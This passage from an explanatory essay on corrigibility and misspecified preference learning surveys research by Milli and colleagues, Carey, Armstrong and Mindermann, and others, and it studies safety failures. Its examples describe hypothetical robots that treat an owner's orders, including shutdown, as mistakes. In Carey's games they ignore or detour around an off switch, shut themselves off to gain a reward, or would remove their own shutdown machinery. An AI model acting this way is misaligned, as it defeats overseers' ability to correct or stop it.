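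The Bayesian robot also has a prior, and $\beta$ determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to that prior. Suppose the robot starts out 70% confident that the owner wants the window closed, and the first order is to open it. If the robot thinks the owner gives the wrong order 10% of the time, its confidence that the owner wants the window open rises from 30% to 79%, and it obeys. If it thinks the owner gives the wrong order 40% of the time, its confidence rises to only 39%, so it leaves the window closed. A maximum-likelihood robot would open the window in both cases, because the order is more probable if the owner wants the window open.

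The "optimal" agent is optimal only if its model is correct, so Milli and colleagues suggest that an approximation may be safer. But the approximation protects only against a wrong estimate of how noisy a noisily rational person is, and they acknowledge that real people are not noisily rational. The Bayesian robot's mistake is also temporary here, since after three orders to open the window it would obey even if it assumed the 40% error rate. The robot that doesn't know about noise gets worse with experience, obeying on the first morning and starting to overrule its owner only after it has learned something.

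### A trial period of blind obedience

Milli and colleagues look for a way for an agent to notice that its model lacks features. They use another property of the maximum-likelihood agent: it follows the first order it receives if some set of weights would make that order the best one (Theorem 4). It has only one order to explain, so it picks weights that fit that order. (This requires an upper limit on the size of the weights, since otherwise larger weights always fit a little better.) A Bayesian agent might refuse, because its prior can outweigh a single order.

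If the maximum-likelihood agent would refuse the first order it receives, no weights on its features can explain that order. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weights make the middle action better than both others, so someone who orders it either has made a mistake or cares about something the features leave out. An agent that receives many orders like this probably has the wrong features.

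The test works as follows:

1. For a trial period of fixed length, the agent obeys every order.
2. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it had ever heard.
3. If its choice matches the order nearly every time, it starts acting on its own estimate of $\theta$ after the trial.
4. If not, it goes on obeying.

In simulations, the agent with a trial of ten orders did better than the plain maximum-likelihood agent when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were missing. Milli and colleagues knew of no equally simple test for the Bayesian optimum.

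The test works best when there are many actions and few known features. An agent that knows only one of the 10 features can explain only two of its 10 actions, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least, so it will find most orders inexplicable and stay obedient. But the window robot has two actions and can explain either, since the owner might like fresh air or dislike it. It passes the trial perfectly and then overrules the owner whenever there is drilling. The evidence of a problem is in the pattern of orders over many days, which the test misses because it checks one order at a time. Carey also gave a counterexample to the test.

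### Why more evidence may not correct a wrong model

If the truth isn't among the hypotheses in an agent's prior, more evidence usually makes the agent more confident in whichever wrong hypothesis predicts the evidence best. Berk was the first to study this, in 1966, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017).

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example. A statistician assumes that the probability of some event, such as a coin landing heads, is either 0.2 or 0.8, and considers both equally likely. The true probability is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses with 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds in favour of 0.8, which is wrong, are $4^{20}$ to 1, or about a trillion to one. The statistician's confidence in 0.8 grows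 more slowly than it would if 0.8 were true, but it keeps growing with more tosses.

The usual measure of "closest" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_0$ is the true distribution of the data and $p_\theta$ is the one that a hypothesis predicts, the posterior tends to settle on the hypothesis that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log \frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right].$$

For the coin, this is about 0.10 for the hypothesis of 0.8 and 0.38 for the hypothesis of 0.2. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version of this result for very general models. Some cases need further assumptions, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin show with examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013). When the result holds, the agent's stated confidence does not indicate whether the agent is right. According to *A comparison of learning rate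 selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a range meant to contain the answer 95% of the time may contain it arbitrarily rarely or often.

The closest hypothesis is the one that best predicts the person's behaviour, which may not be the one that best describes what they want. Suppose the robot files the papers on the study floor every evening, and the owner objects every time. The owner has laid them out in the order needed for writing, so filing them is worth −20. The robot considers only two possibilities, that the owner would value a tidy study (+10) or doesn't care (−1, for the wasted effort). Its designers have told it that people are irrationally attached to clutter, and it expects an owner who would value a tidy study to object 60% of the time and one who doesn't care to object 20% of the time.

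The robot starts at 50–50, so it expects filing to be worth 4.5. Each objection is three times as likely from an owner who would value a tidy study, so it triples the odds in favour of filing. After one objection the robot is 75% confident and expects 7.25. After ten, the odds are 59,049 to 1 and it expects almost exactly 10. If the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot counts that as an eleventh objection and becomes even more confident that the owner will be grateful for the filing.

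The designers would have prevented this failure if they had given a probability of just 1% to the hypothesis that the owner wants the papers left alone, and had assumed that such an owner always objects. After eight objections, this would have become the robot's leading hypothesis. Because so much harm was at stake, the robot would have stopped filing even earlier. The failure therefore came from the missing hypothesis combined with the wrong model of bias, and the robot's uncertainty between its two existing hypotheses did not prevent it.

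*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this criticism to assistance games in general. An agent in such a game still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, even though the model includes uncertainty. The agent may be unsure which utility function a person has, but it assumes that they have one. If some of a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them, there is no true utility function for the agent to find.

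### What an observer can get wrong about a person

In the filing example the designers entered a false belief about bias, but models of people can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Steinhardt and Evans described several in the blog post *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), though they considered the method promising overall. An observer may be wrong about which actions a person can take, what the person knows, or what the person is planning. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk.

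Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small experiment on procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last one. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. One program modeled Alice as rational apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finally did the task, the program explained the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly its starting value. A second program included the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs, a bias called hyperbolic discounting. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

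An AI that had learned like the first program might have cancelled Alice's paper on the seventh day and treated her protest as noise.

A wrong model can also predict behaviour very well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could be right every time, but a small error in its account of the plan could bring it below 99%, and a learning algorithm that selects only for accuracy would then choose the wrong model. That model would fail if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person would keep doing the boring task.

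Even unlimited variation in the data wouldn't solve every case. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. In a wide range of situations, he would behave the same way whether he valued smoking or was addicted and didn't value it. An assistant would have to know which was true to tell whether offering him a cigarette would help him. Steinhardt and Evans think people decide such questions from their experience of addiction and their insight into others, which are hard to write down as formal assumptions.

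People change as well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error assumed that a person's way of behaving stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning. The proof of Theorem 3 also assumes that a person's way of giving orders stays fixed. A robot that has spent a month learning from a new owner's mistakes could keep overruling the owner after the mistakes have stopped.

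### Separating values from mistakes

More data and computing power might not solve these problems. In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, you have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

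A perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. In the terms of Milli and colleagues, the whole autonomy advantage comes from orders that the agent correctly identifies as errors. So the model of error is, as Christiano puts it, "the main affair". Yet making a model's predictions more accurate, which is the usual way to improve it, doesn't help to sort good decisions from bad ones.

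Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might supply the answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this difficulty as theorems. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the behaviour $\pi$ perfectly and has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. They first prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they choose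 the planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

The owner who has the window closed on noisy days could therefore be any of these people:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses | What the robot should do when told to close the window |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh air on quiet days, silence on noisy ones | Correctly | Close it |
| Fresh air every day | Correctly, except that noise makes them panic | Leave it open |
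| A closed window on quiet days, an open one on noisy days | Always picks the worse option | Leave it open |
| Nothing in particular | By habit | It doesn't matter |

All four would give the same orders forever. The robot that lacked a feature for noise couldn't consider the first possibility, and even a robot with that feature can't tell the first from the second by watching.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this doesn't help. Some of the simplest pairs are useless:

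- The person has no preferences, and their planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do at every moment, and always fails.

Each of these takes hardly more code than the behaviour itself. An agent that settled on the second would be blindly obedient, and one that settled on the third would do anything except what the person told it to do. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account $(p, R)$ from its negation $(-p, -R)$, which fits the behaviour equally well and takes only a slightly longer program.

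Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account would be more complex than the useless ones, and they argue for this informally. A full account would have to include the size of every human bias. For instance, people name higher prices after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is very short.

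Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that a machine could learn human values. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and designers could try to build them into a machine. Steinhardt and Evans mention one candidate, which is that a choice reflects someone's values better if they have thought about it for a long time, taken advice or tried out the options first. An agent with this assumption might discount a snap decision to press the off switch but respect a considered one. The agent can't test any such assumption against behaviour, so designers have to get this part of its model right from the start.

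### How much error the inference can tolerate

If no model of people will be perfect, it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. The pessimistic answer is that, when actions vary continuously, a very small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model on exactly the actions the agent observes, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

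The optimistic result rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the estimate the agent would make with the true model of the person, $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate it makes with its own model, $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simple grid worlds and in a Moon-landing game, with both simulated biases and real human players. They also found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

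Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors leave the agent with exactly the right ranking of possible policies. They confirmed that the noisily rational model tolerates any error in $\beta$, as Milli and colleagues had found for their agent, but showed that it tolerates no other error. A model that assumes perfectly rational behaviour tolerates no error, even by the weaker standard of identifying the best policies. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which measures how much less a person values later rewards than earlier ones.

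Requiring an exact match is strict, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, when it ranks policies as the true reward does, to 1, when it ranks them in the opposite order. However small the mistake about the discount rate or about how actions affect the world, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5, at which point the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

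A tiny mistake about a person's patience can matter a great deal. Suppose a reward function gives a person 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, the penalty is worth −950 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel and have no effect on behaviour. If the true factor is 0.94, the penalty is worth only −940, and the person gains 10 by visiting the room. An observer who assumes 0.95 will think the reward and penalty are irrelevant and look for another reason for the visits. Scaling up both amounts can make the effect arbitrarily large.

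These are worst-case results, so they don't show that typical errors are this large. People probably don't have values made up of huge rewards and penalties that almost cancel, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of the negative results. Their scale also ignores how much the person cares. Someone who is almost indifferent between two options behaves in nearly the same way whichever they slightly prefer, so a small misreading of their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. The scale counts this as a large error, though it would hardly matter to the person. Skalse and Abate also criticise the optimistic result for relying on a condition that may not hold in ordinary circumstances. Their longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments from 2021 in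 which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, and better models reduced them.

Even a small error in the inferred reward can matter once an agent acts on it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one, so they limit the error in the reward rather than the harm it does. Searching through many plans also amplifies small errors. Suppose the robot compares a hundred plans for the study, each of which would leave the owner worse off by 1, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about +1.5. The owner would be right to reject all hundred, but a robot that takes its estimates at face value will count the rejection as a mistake.

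## Errors in the reward function: incorrigibility in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Milli and colleagues gave their agent the wrong list of features. Carey instead put the error in the reward function, the rule that turns knowledge of a person into a score. An agent with this kind of error can be unsure what the person wants, take every order into account, and still interpret an order to shut down as a mistake.

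### A reward function drawn by lot

Carey starts from the supervision POMDP of Milli and colleagues, in which the agent doesn't know the parameter θ but knows the function that gives the reward for each action once θ is fixed. Carey drops the assumption that the agent knows this function. Before play begins, one random draw sets θ and another sets the agent's reward function, which may differ from the person's. The agent is unaware of the second draw, so it treats its own function as the true one. It uses Bayes' rule to learn about θ, starting from a correct prior.

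Carey also adds an off state, which ends the game, and "button states", the only states where the person can order a shutdown. The agent assumes that the person nearly always gives the best order. With probability ε, below 1%, the person picks an order at random instead.

For each game, Carey asks whether the person has any way of giving orders that makes the expected reward positive. If not, the person would do better to leave the agent in its box.

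### The game without an off switch

Carey's games consist of abstract states and actions, but the household robot can illustrate them. The robot can either clear the papers out of the study or dust the shelves. Dusting is worth 1 to the owner. Clearing is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 (the papers are rubbish) or 1 (the owner needs them), so it is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.9, the robot has this reward function. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, and the robot scores clearing at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

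Suppose the owner always gives the right order:

| Robot's function | Papers | Probability | Robot's action | Owner's reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rubbish | 45% | Clears | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | Needed | 45% | Dusts | 1 | 0.45 |
| Faulty | Rubbish | 5% | Clears | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | Needed | 5% | Clears | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05, and Carey shows that no other way of giving orders can make it positive. The faulty robot clears the study whatever its owner says, so the last row always contributes −2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the total can't exceed −0.6. The highest total the owner can actually achieve is −1.05, because an owner who needs the papers can never get more than 1.

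The faulty robot ignores an order to dust because it treats the order as a mistake. A robot with the correct function becomes more than 99.5% sure that the papers matter when its owner orders dusting. Under the faulty function, clearing beats dusting whether θ is 0 or 1, so the robot concludes that a sensible owner would only order dusting by mistake. Because that mistake is equally likely in both cases, the robot stays at 50–50 and expects clearing to be worth 28. Milli and colleagues had proved that an agent of this type never follows an order that isn't best under any value of θ. Even if the robot learned θ for certain, it would still clear the study, because clearing would be worth either 2 or 54, and dusting only 1.

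The negative total depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the probability of the sign error is $q$, the owner's best expected reward is $1.5 - 25.5q$, which is positive when $q$ is below about 5.9%. At an error rate of 1%, the expected reward would be about 1.25, so the robot would be worth having. Carey assumes a rate of 10%, and the paper doesn't estimate how often such errors occur. But the faulty robot's behavior doesn't depend on $q$, and its behavior is the part of the result that bears on corrigibility.

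### An off switch that the robot may ignore

The next version of the example adds an off switch in the hall, which the robot has to cross on its way to the study. Shutting down is worth 0 to both the owner and the robot. Once the robot is in the hall, the owner can order it to stop, but the robot treats this like any other order and decides for itself whether to obey.

The faulty robot compares a reward of 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, so it keeps walking. The owner's best expected reward is still −1.05. A robot with the correct reward function doesn't need to be stopped, because it is already dusting if the owner wants the papers. The owner needs to switch off only the faulty robot, so the switch fails whenever it is needed. This violates the first of the four conditions in *Corrigibility*, that the agent should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.

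### Forcing the robot to obey

Carey next hard-codes obedience. In the hall, the robot shuts down whenever the owner orders it to. Otherwise, it reasons as before. The robot knows that it works this way.

The owner can now expect a positive reward. In Carey's example, the owner always orders dusting, and orders a shutdown if the robot enters the hall anyway. The correct robot dusts, for a reward of 1, and the faulty one is switched off, for a reward of 0, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. An owner who lets the robot clear the study when the papers are rubbish can expect 1.45. The faulty robot's beliefs are still wrong, but they no longer affect what it does once it is in the hall.

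This works only while the hall is the one way to the study. Carey adds a path around the button, such as a garden door in the house. The faulty robot doesn't expect its owner to have a good reason to stop it, but it expects the occasional slip. In the hall, one random order in four would be a shutdown, so the robot puts the risk of a mistaken shutdown at up to 0.25%. For a plan worth 28, that risk lowers the expected value by up to 0.07. Using the garden door carries no penalty, so the robot takes it, and the owner is back at −1.05. This breaks the second condition, that the agent should have no incentive to prevent a press.

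*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which cites Carey's result, compares incorrigible systems to a crafty employee who uses legal technicalities to avoid being fired. The comparison fits the detour better than the robot that ignores the switch. An employer's right to dismiss someone is like a hard-coded override, and it is little use against an employee who can always avoid being present to be dismissed.

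The robot that needs stopping avoids the switch by going round by the garden, but Carey's payoffs imply that the robot with the correct function, which seldom needs stopping, will go past it. If ε is 0.9%, then after an order to clear the study this robot still assigns a probability of at least 0.3% to the owner needing the papers. If the owner does need them, a press of the switch in the hall will prevent a loss of 50, so going past the switch adds about 0.15 to the robot's expected payoff. The risk of a mistaken press subtracts less than 0.005. The robot therefore walks through the hall, as one would expect from Theorem 1 of the off-switch game.

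### Paying the robot to stop

If hard-coding isn't enough, designers might try to change the robot's reward function. Carey's first attempt gives the robot a reward of 100 for shutting down, although shutting down is worth nothing to the owner. Since 100 is more than 54, both the correct and the faulty robot go straight to the hall and switch themselves off without waiting for an order, so the owner always gets 0. This breaks the third condition, that the agent should have no incentive to press its own button.

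Soares and colleagues had feared that an AI would alarm people into pressing the button, but Carey's robot has no need to, because it can reach the switch itself. The owner is better off with a certain 0 than with −1.05. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), a philosophical defence of such rewards, relies on a similar comparison. It presents the goal of being shut down as a tripwire, so that an AI that works out how to escape control turns itself off instead of harming anyone. In Carey's game the robot switches itself off every time, including the 90% of times when nothing is wrong.

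A more careful payment uses utility indifference. In the simple version that Carey tries, the robot receives for shutting down exactly what it would have expected from carrying on once it was in the hall. For the faulty robot this is 2 + 52θ, so it loses nothing if the owner stops it. Everything then depends on the garden door:

- If the door costs the robot 0.01, it expects 27.99 from the detour and 28 from the hall. It takes the hall, and the owner can switch it off. The orders that gave 0.9 before give 0.9 again.
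- If the door gains the robot 0.01, it expects 28.01 from the detour. It takes the door, and the owner can do no better than −1.05.

A change of 0.02 in the robot's reward therefore determines whether the owner loses 50. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small penalty, because an agent might find another use for the physical parts or computing power that the shutdown button uses.

Indifference also changes how the robot behaves when its reward function has no error. Without the payment, it would have given up as much as 0.15 to go past the switch. With the payment, it also takes the garden door for a gain of 0.01, because it no longer benefits from a justified press. Soares and colleagues had found the same fault in an indifferent agent that builds other machines but won't use any resources to make them respond to the button.

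Carey connects the two cases by reinterpreting the detour. Taking the door has the same effect on the game as removing the parts of the robot that carry out the orders to dust and to shut down, so a robot that would take the door for 0.01 would also turn itself into a robot without an off switch for 0.01. This breaks the fourth condition, that any successors should also obey shutdown commands. The evidence on this condition is weaker than on the other three because it comes from reinterpreting the same numbers, not from a separate game.

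The compensating reward could instead equal what the robot would get by avoiding shutdown, including the detour. The robot would then be indifferent, and its reward function would not determine what it did. One could add a rule that it follows the person's order whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so it would defer every time, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy, a problem Carey left unsolved.

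The results of all seven games are as follows. The values are for the best orders the owner can give.

| Game | What the faulty robot does | Owner's best expected reward | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Clears the study | −1.05 | (no button) |
| Switch it may ignore | Walks past the switch | −1.05 | 1 |
| Hard-coded obedience | Stops when told | 1.45 | none in this game |
| The same, with a free detour | Avoids the switch | −1.05 | 2 and 4 |
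| Reward of 100 for shutdown | Switches itself off | 0 | 3 |
| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Stops when told | at least 0.9 | none in this game |
| Indifference, detour gains 0.01 | Avoids the switch | −1.05 | 2 and 4 |

No robot in the table breaks all four conditions. Each failure except the last follows an attempt to fix the previous one. The last comes from changing the penalty for the detour.

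### Why the earlier theorems do not cover these games

Theorem 1 of *The Off-Switch Game* and Theorem 1 of *Should Robots be Obedient?* are both correct, and Carey's games contradict neither. Both theorems treat the average over the agent's beliefs as the true average. *The Off-Switch Game* explicitly assumes that nature draws the plan's value from the same distribution as the agent's initial belief about the plan. *Should Robots be Obedient?* requires the agent to have the correct posterior over θ. An agent with that posterior disobeys an order only when doing so really is better on average.

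Carey's faulty robot has the wrong posterior. When an owner who needs the papers orders dusting, the order is almost conclusive evidence about θ, but the robot's posterior is still 50%. Repeating the order doesn't help, because the robot interprets each repetition as another mistake by the owner. When the robot overrules the owner, it expects to gain 27, but the owner loses 51.

Carey attributes the failure to the posterior over θ, but the robot's beliefs about what each value of θ implies also contribute, since it would clear the study even if it knew θ. In the terms of the off-switch game, clearing the study has a value $U$ of either 2 or −50, but the robot believes it is either 2 or 54. Theorem 1 guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if the agent gives some probability to $U$ being negative. This robot gives it none: it is as uncertain about θ as it could be, but still certain that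 its plan is good. Its incentive to wait is therefore zero with a perfectly rational owner and slightly negative with one who sometimes makes mistakes, as the theorem predicts.

A defender of the Berkeley approach could answer that the robot should have been less sure. Suppose the designers had made it assign only 1% probability to the function 2 − 52θ and 99% to the faulty one. Its initial probability that clearing would do harm is then 0.5%. With ε at 0.9%, a single order to dust raises this to about 53%, because the order makes sense under that hypothesis and is a rare mistake under all the others. The expected value of clearing falls to about −13, so the robot dusts and never reaches the hall.

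A little uncertainty in the right place would have been enough, as it would have been for the robot that filed its owner's papers. Carey replies that the designers would have to know where to put it. To be corrigible in this way, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so real designers will use shortcuts. Those shortcuts must be free of serious bugs and must let the agent learn whatever turns out to be important in unforeseen situations. Soares and colleagues had hoped for a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed. A prior over θ doesn't achieve this, because the agent has no uncertainty about the reasoning process it uses to apply that prior.

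### A fault that the trial period misses

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed would have caught the sign error if the owner could have played the first game repeatedly. An owner who needs the papers would order dusting every day. The robot would find that no θ explains these orders, conclude that its model was wrong, and keep obeying. Carey therefore needed a different fault to show that the test can fail.

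In Carey's counterexample, the person chooses between a better action and a worse one at every step, but the agent's model doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a robot has a single category, "tidy away the papers", that covers both putting them in a drawer and putting them in the recycling. When the robot tidies, it always uses the recycling. During a ten-day trial, the owner chooses the drawer every time. The robot records each choice as "tidy away the papers", which is what it would have chosen too. It therefore gets a perfect score, concludes that its model is sound, and throws the papers out from the eleventh day on. The losses have no limit, because the robot doesn't interpret anything the owner does afterwards as a disagreement.

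Carey adds that if shutting down were the better action, the robot could ignore shutdown commands permanently. Its own record would show that it had always done what its owner wanted.

Carey's counterexample shows, as intended, that the robot's test of itself can fail. A person might still notice the error. If the robot also used the muddled category to interpret orders, it would put the papers in the recycling on the first day of the trial, and an owner who was watching could return it to the shop. The missing feature in the window example is harder to spot, because a robot that obeys every order during its trial gives its owner no visible sign of the error.

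### How far the result extends to other errors

In all seven games, the mistake is a wrong sign in one term of the reward function. Carey states that, with trivial changes to the games, a wrong prior would produce the same failures, and that a wrong discount rate would cause related problems, but doesn't work out either case. The claim about priors fits the coffee robot, whose prior gave sleep a probability of zero, so that no evidence could make it stop.

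Sign errors happen in practice. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model at OpenAI on a reward learned from people's judgements of its text. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the same bug reversed a penalty that kept the text close to natural language, so the model still wrote fluently. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

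In that case, as in Carey's games, people gave honest feedback and the system used it backwards. More disapproval would only have made the output worse. But the researchers could stop the system and fix the code, because the model had no way to resist and no plans that shutdown would interrupt. We also can't tell from one incident how common such bugs are, or how many would survive testing in a more capable system. Carey's error would be harder to find than OpenAI's, since 2 + 52θ and 2 − 52θ are equal when θ is 0, so a tester whose papers were rubbish could order the study cleared repeatedly without seeing anything wrong.

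An agent may also be impossible to correct when its reward function is right and the true goal is among its hypotheses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the person's shape requires the next block to go at the side, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, so it expects someone who wants the other shape to choose the side half the time. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the right shape. If the robot started with a probability of 0.3 for that shape, the probability rises to 0.46, and the robot completes the wrong one. A block on top would convince the robot that the person wants the other shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the right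 shape is below one third, the person has no move that prevents the mistake.

The error there is in the robot's model of the person. If the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it, it can immediately infer from the block at the side what the person wants. The person in this game has no off switch and can't speak, so the result concerns correction in general more than shutdown. But it shows that Carey's conclusion doesn't depend on an error as crude as a typo.

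### The objection that any design can be miscoded

Every safety mechanism fails if someone builds it wrongly. A programmer who can make a mistake in a reward function can also make one in an override, so it may seem unfair to reject the Berkeley proposal because it fails when the reward function contains a bug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claimed that it would work in that case, and had named misspecification as a subject for later work.

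Carey answers that people need a shutdown button when every other assurance has failed, for instance when a system is ignoring its operators and nobody yet knows why. Carey accepts that any button requires some part of the system to still work, but objects to how much must work if the agent decides for itself whether to shut down. Its prior, its reward function and the way it sorts actions into categories must all be free of critical errors, and designers who could guarantee that would hardly need the button.

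For a rough comparison using these games, suppose the programmers also have a 10% chance of getting the hard-coded override wrong, independently of the sign error. The override then fails in one tenth of the cases in which the owner needs it, while the switch that the robot may ignore fails in all of them. The expected loss from the faulty robot falls from 2.5 to 0.25, and the owner's best expected reward rises from −1.05 to 1.2. The override is just as likely to be wrong as the reward function in this example, but it helps because the two errors are independent.

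But an override also obeys bad orders, including those of the toddler in the self-driving car. Carey's games leave out this drawback because the owner never presses the switch by mistake. If the owner wrongly stopped one good plan in ten, the hard-coded robot would be worth 1.35 instead of 1.45. That reduction is small compared with a possible loss of 50, but it would not be small if the faulty robot could do only slight damage or if a toddler controlled the switch.

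The objection has more force against the garden door. The override there works exactly as its programmers intended but doesn't help the owner, because the robot's wrong values determine whether it ever comes within reach. Separating the switch from the agent's values is therefore not enough if those values can still give the agent a reason to avoid the switch. Carey proposes a small, verified shutdown module and an agent that has no incentive to remove it and some incentive to keep it, and thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. When MIRI announced the paper, it similarly concluded that an AI that learns its utility function still needs further lines of defence.

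## Is it a failure if the agent has learned the right values? Replies and counter-replies

A robot may keep its owner away from the off switch because it knows what the owner wants, or because it is sure of something false. The robot that read its owner's letters and became sure they wanted a guest bedroom could be right or wrong. If the owner does want a bedroom, they get a room worth 1 instead of the 0.7 they would have managed alone. If they want the study left as it is, they lose the study.

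An agent is *well-specified* if its prior gives the person's true values a probability above zero and its model of how people behave is right. As evidence comes in, such an agent moves towards the truth, though it stays unsure between candidates that no evidence could separate. It defers less over time because the person has less left to teach it. A misspecified agent can also grow confident and stop deferring, like the robot that took every objection to its filing as encouragement, but its conclusions may be wrong.

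An agent with a broad prior can still be misspecified. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the robot's hypotheses included the right shape, but it built the wrong one because it interpreted the person's moves too literally.

The robot's behaviour at the switch doesn't reveal whether it is well-specified or misspecified, and people who disagree about whether it is a failure when a robot stops deferring often have different kinds of agent in mind. Carey's faulty robots are all misspecified. Milli and colleagues proved their theorems for a well-specified agent and then removed features from its model. Yudkowsky's learning-first argument applies to both kinds, but the alarm comes from his further belief that the agent's final values will be far from what people want.

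### Russell's case in *Human Compatible*

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell proposes three principles for AI. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell argues from present-day systems that optimise one easily measured quantity instead of everything people care about, and discusses the far future only when the argument requires it.

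In the book's running example, a robot called Robbie helps its owner, Harriet. Neth later adapted the hotel booking from this example. The booking is equally likely to be worth any value between −40 and 60, so on average booking at once is worth 10 and asking Harriet first is worth 18.

Russell had made the same argument in conference slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published. He added that AI researchers had largely ignored uncertainty about objectives, even though other kinds of uncertainty had been central to the field since the early 1980s.

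This argument applies to a well-specified robot with a competent owner. If the robot's payoff differs from the owner's true objective, the owner may press the switch when the robot would get a higher payoff by carrying on.

### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander's October 2022 essay on the dispute, published on Astral Codex Ten, ends with a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. The essay describes an AI that is sure people want paperclips and unsure only of the colour. Russell objected that an AI could be certain of something so bad only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility. In the Berkeley proposal, the AI starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. While it can still learn, it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more.

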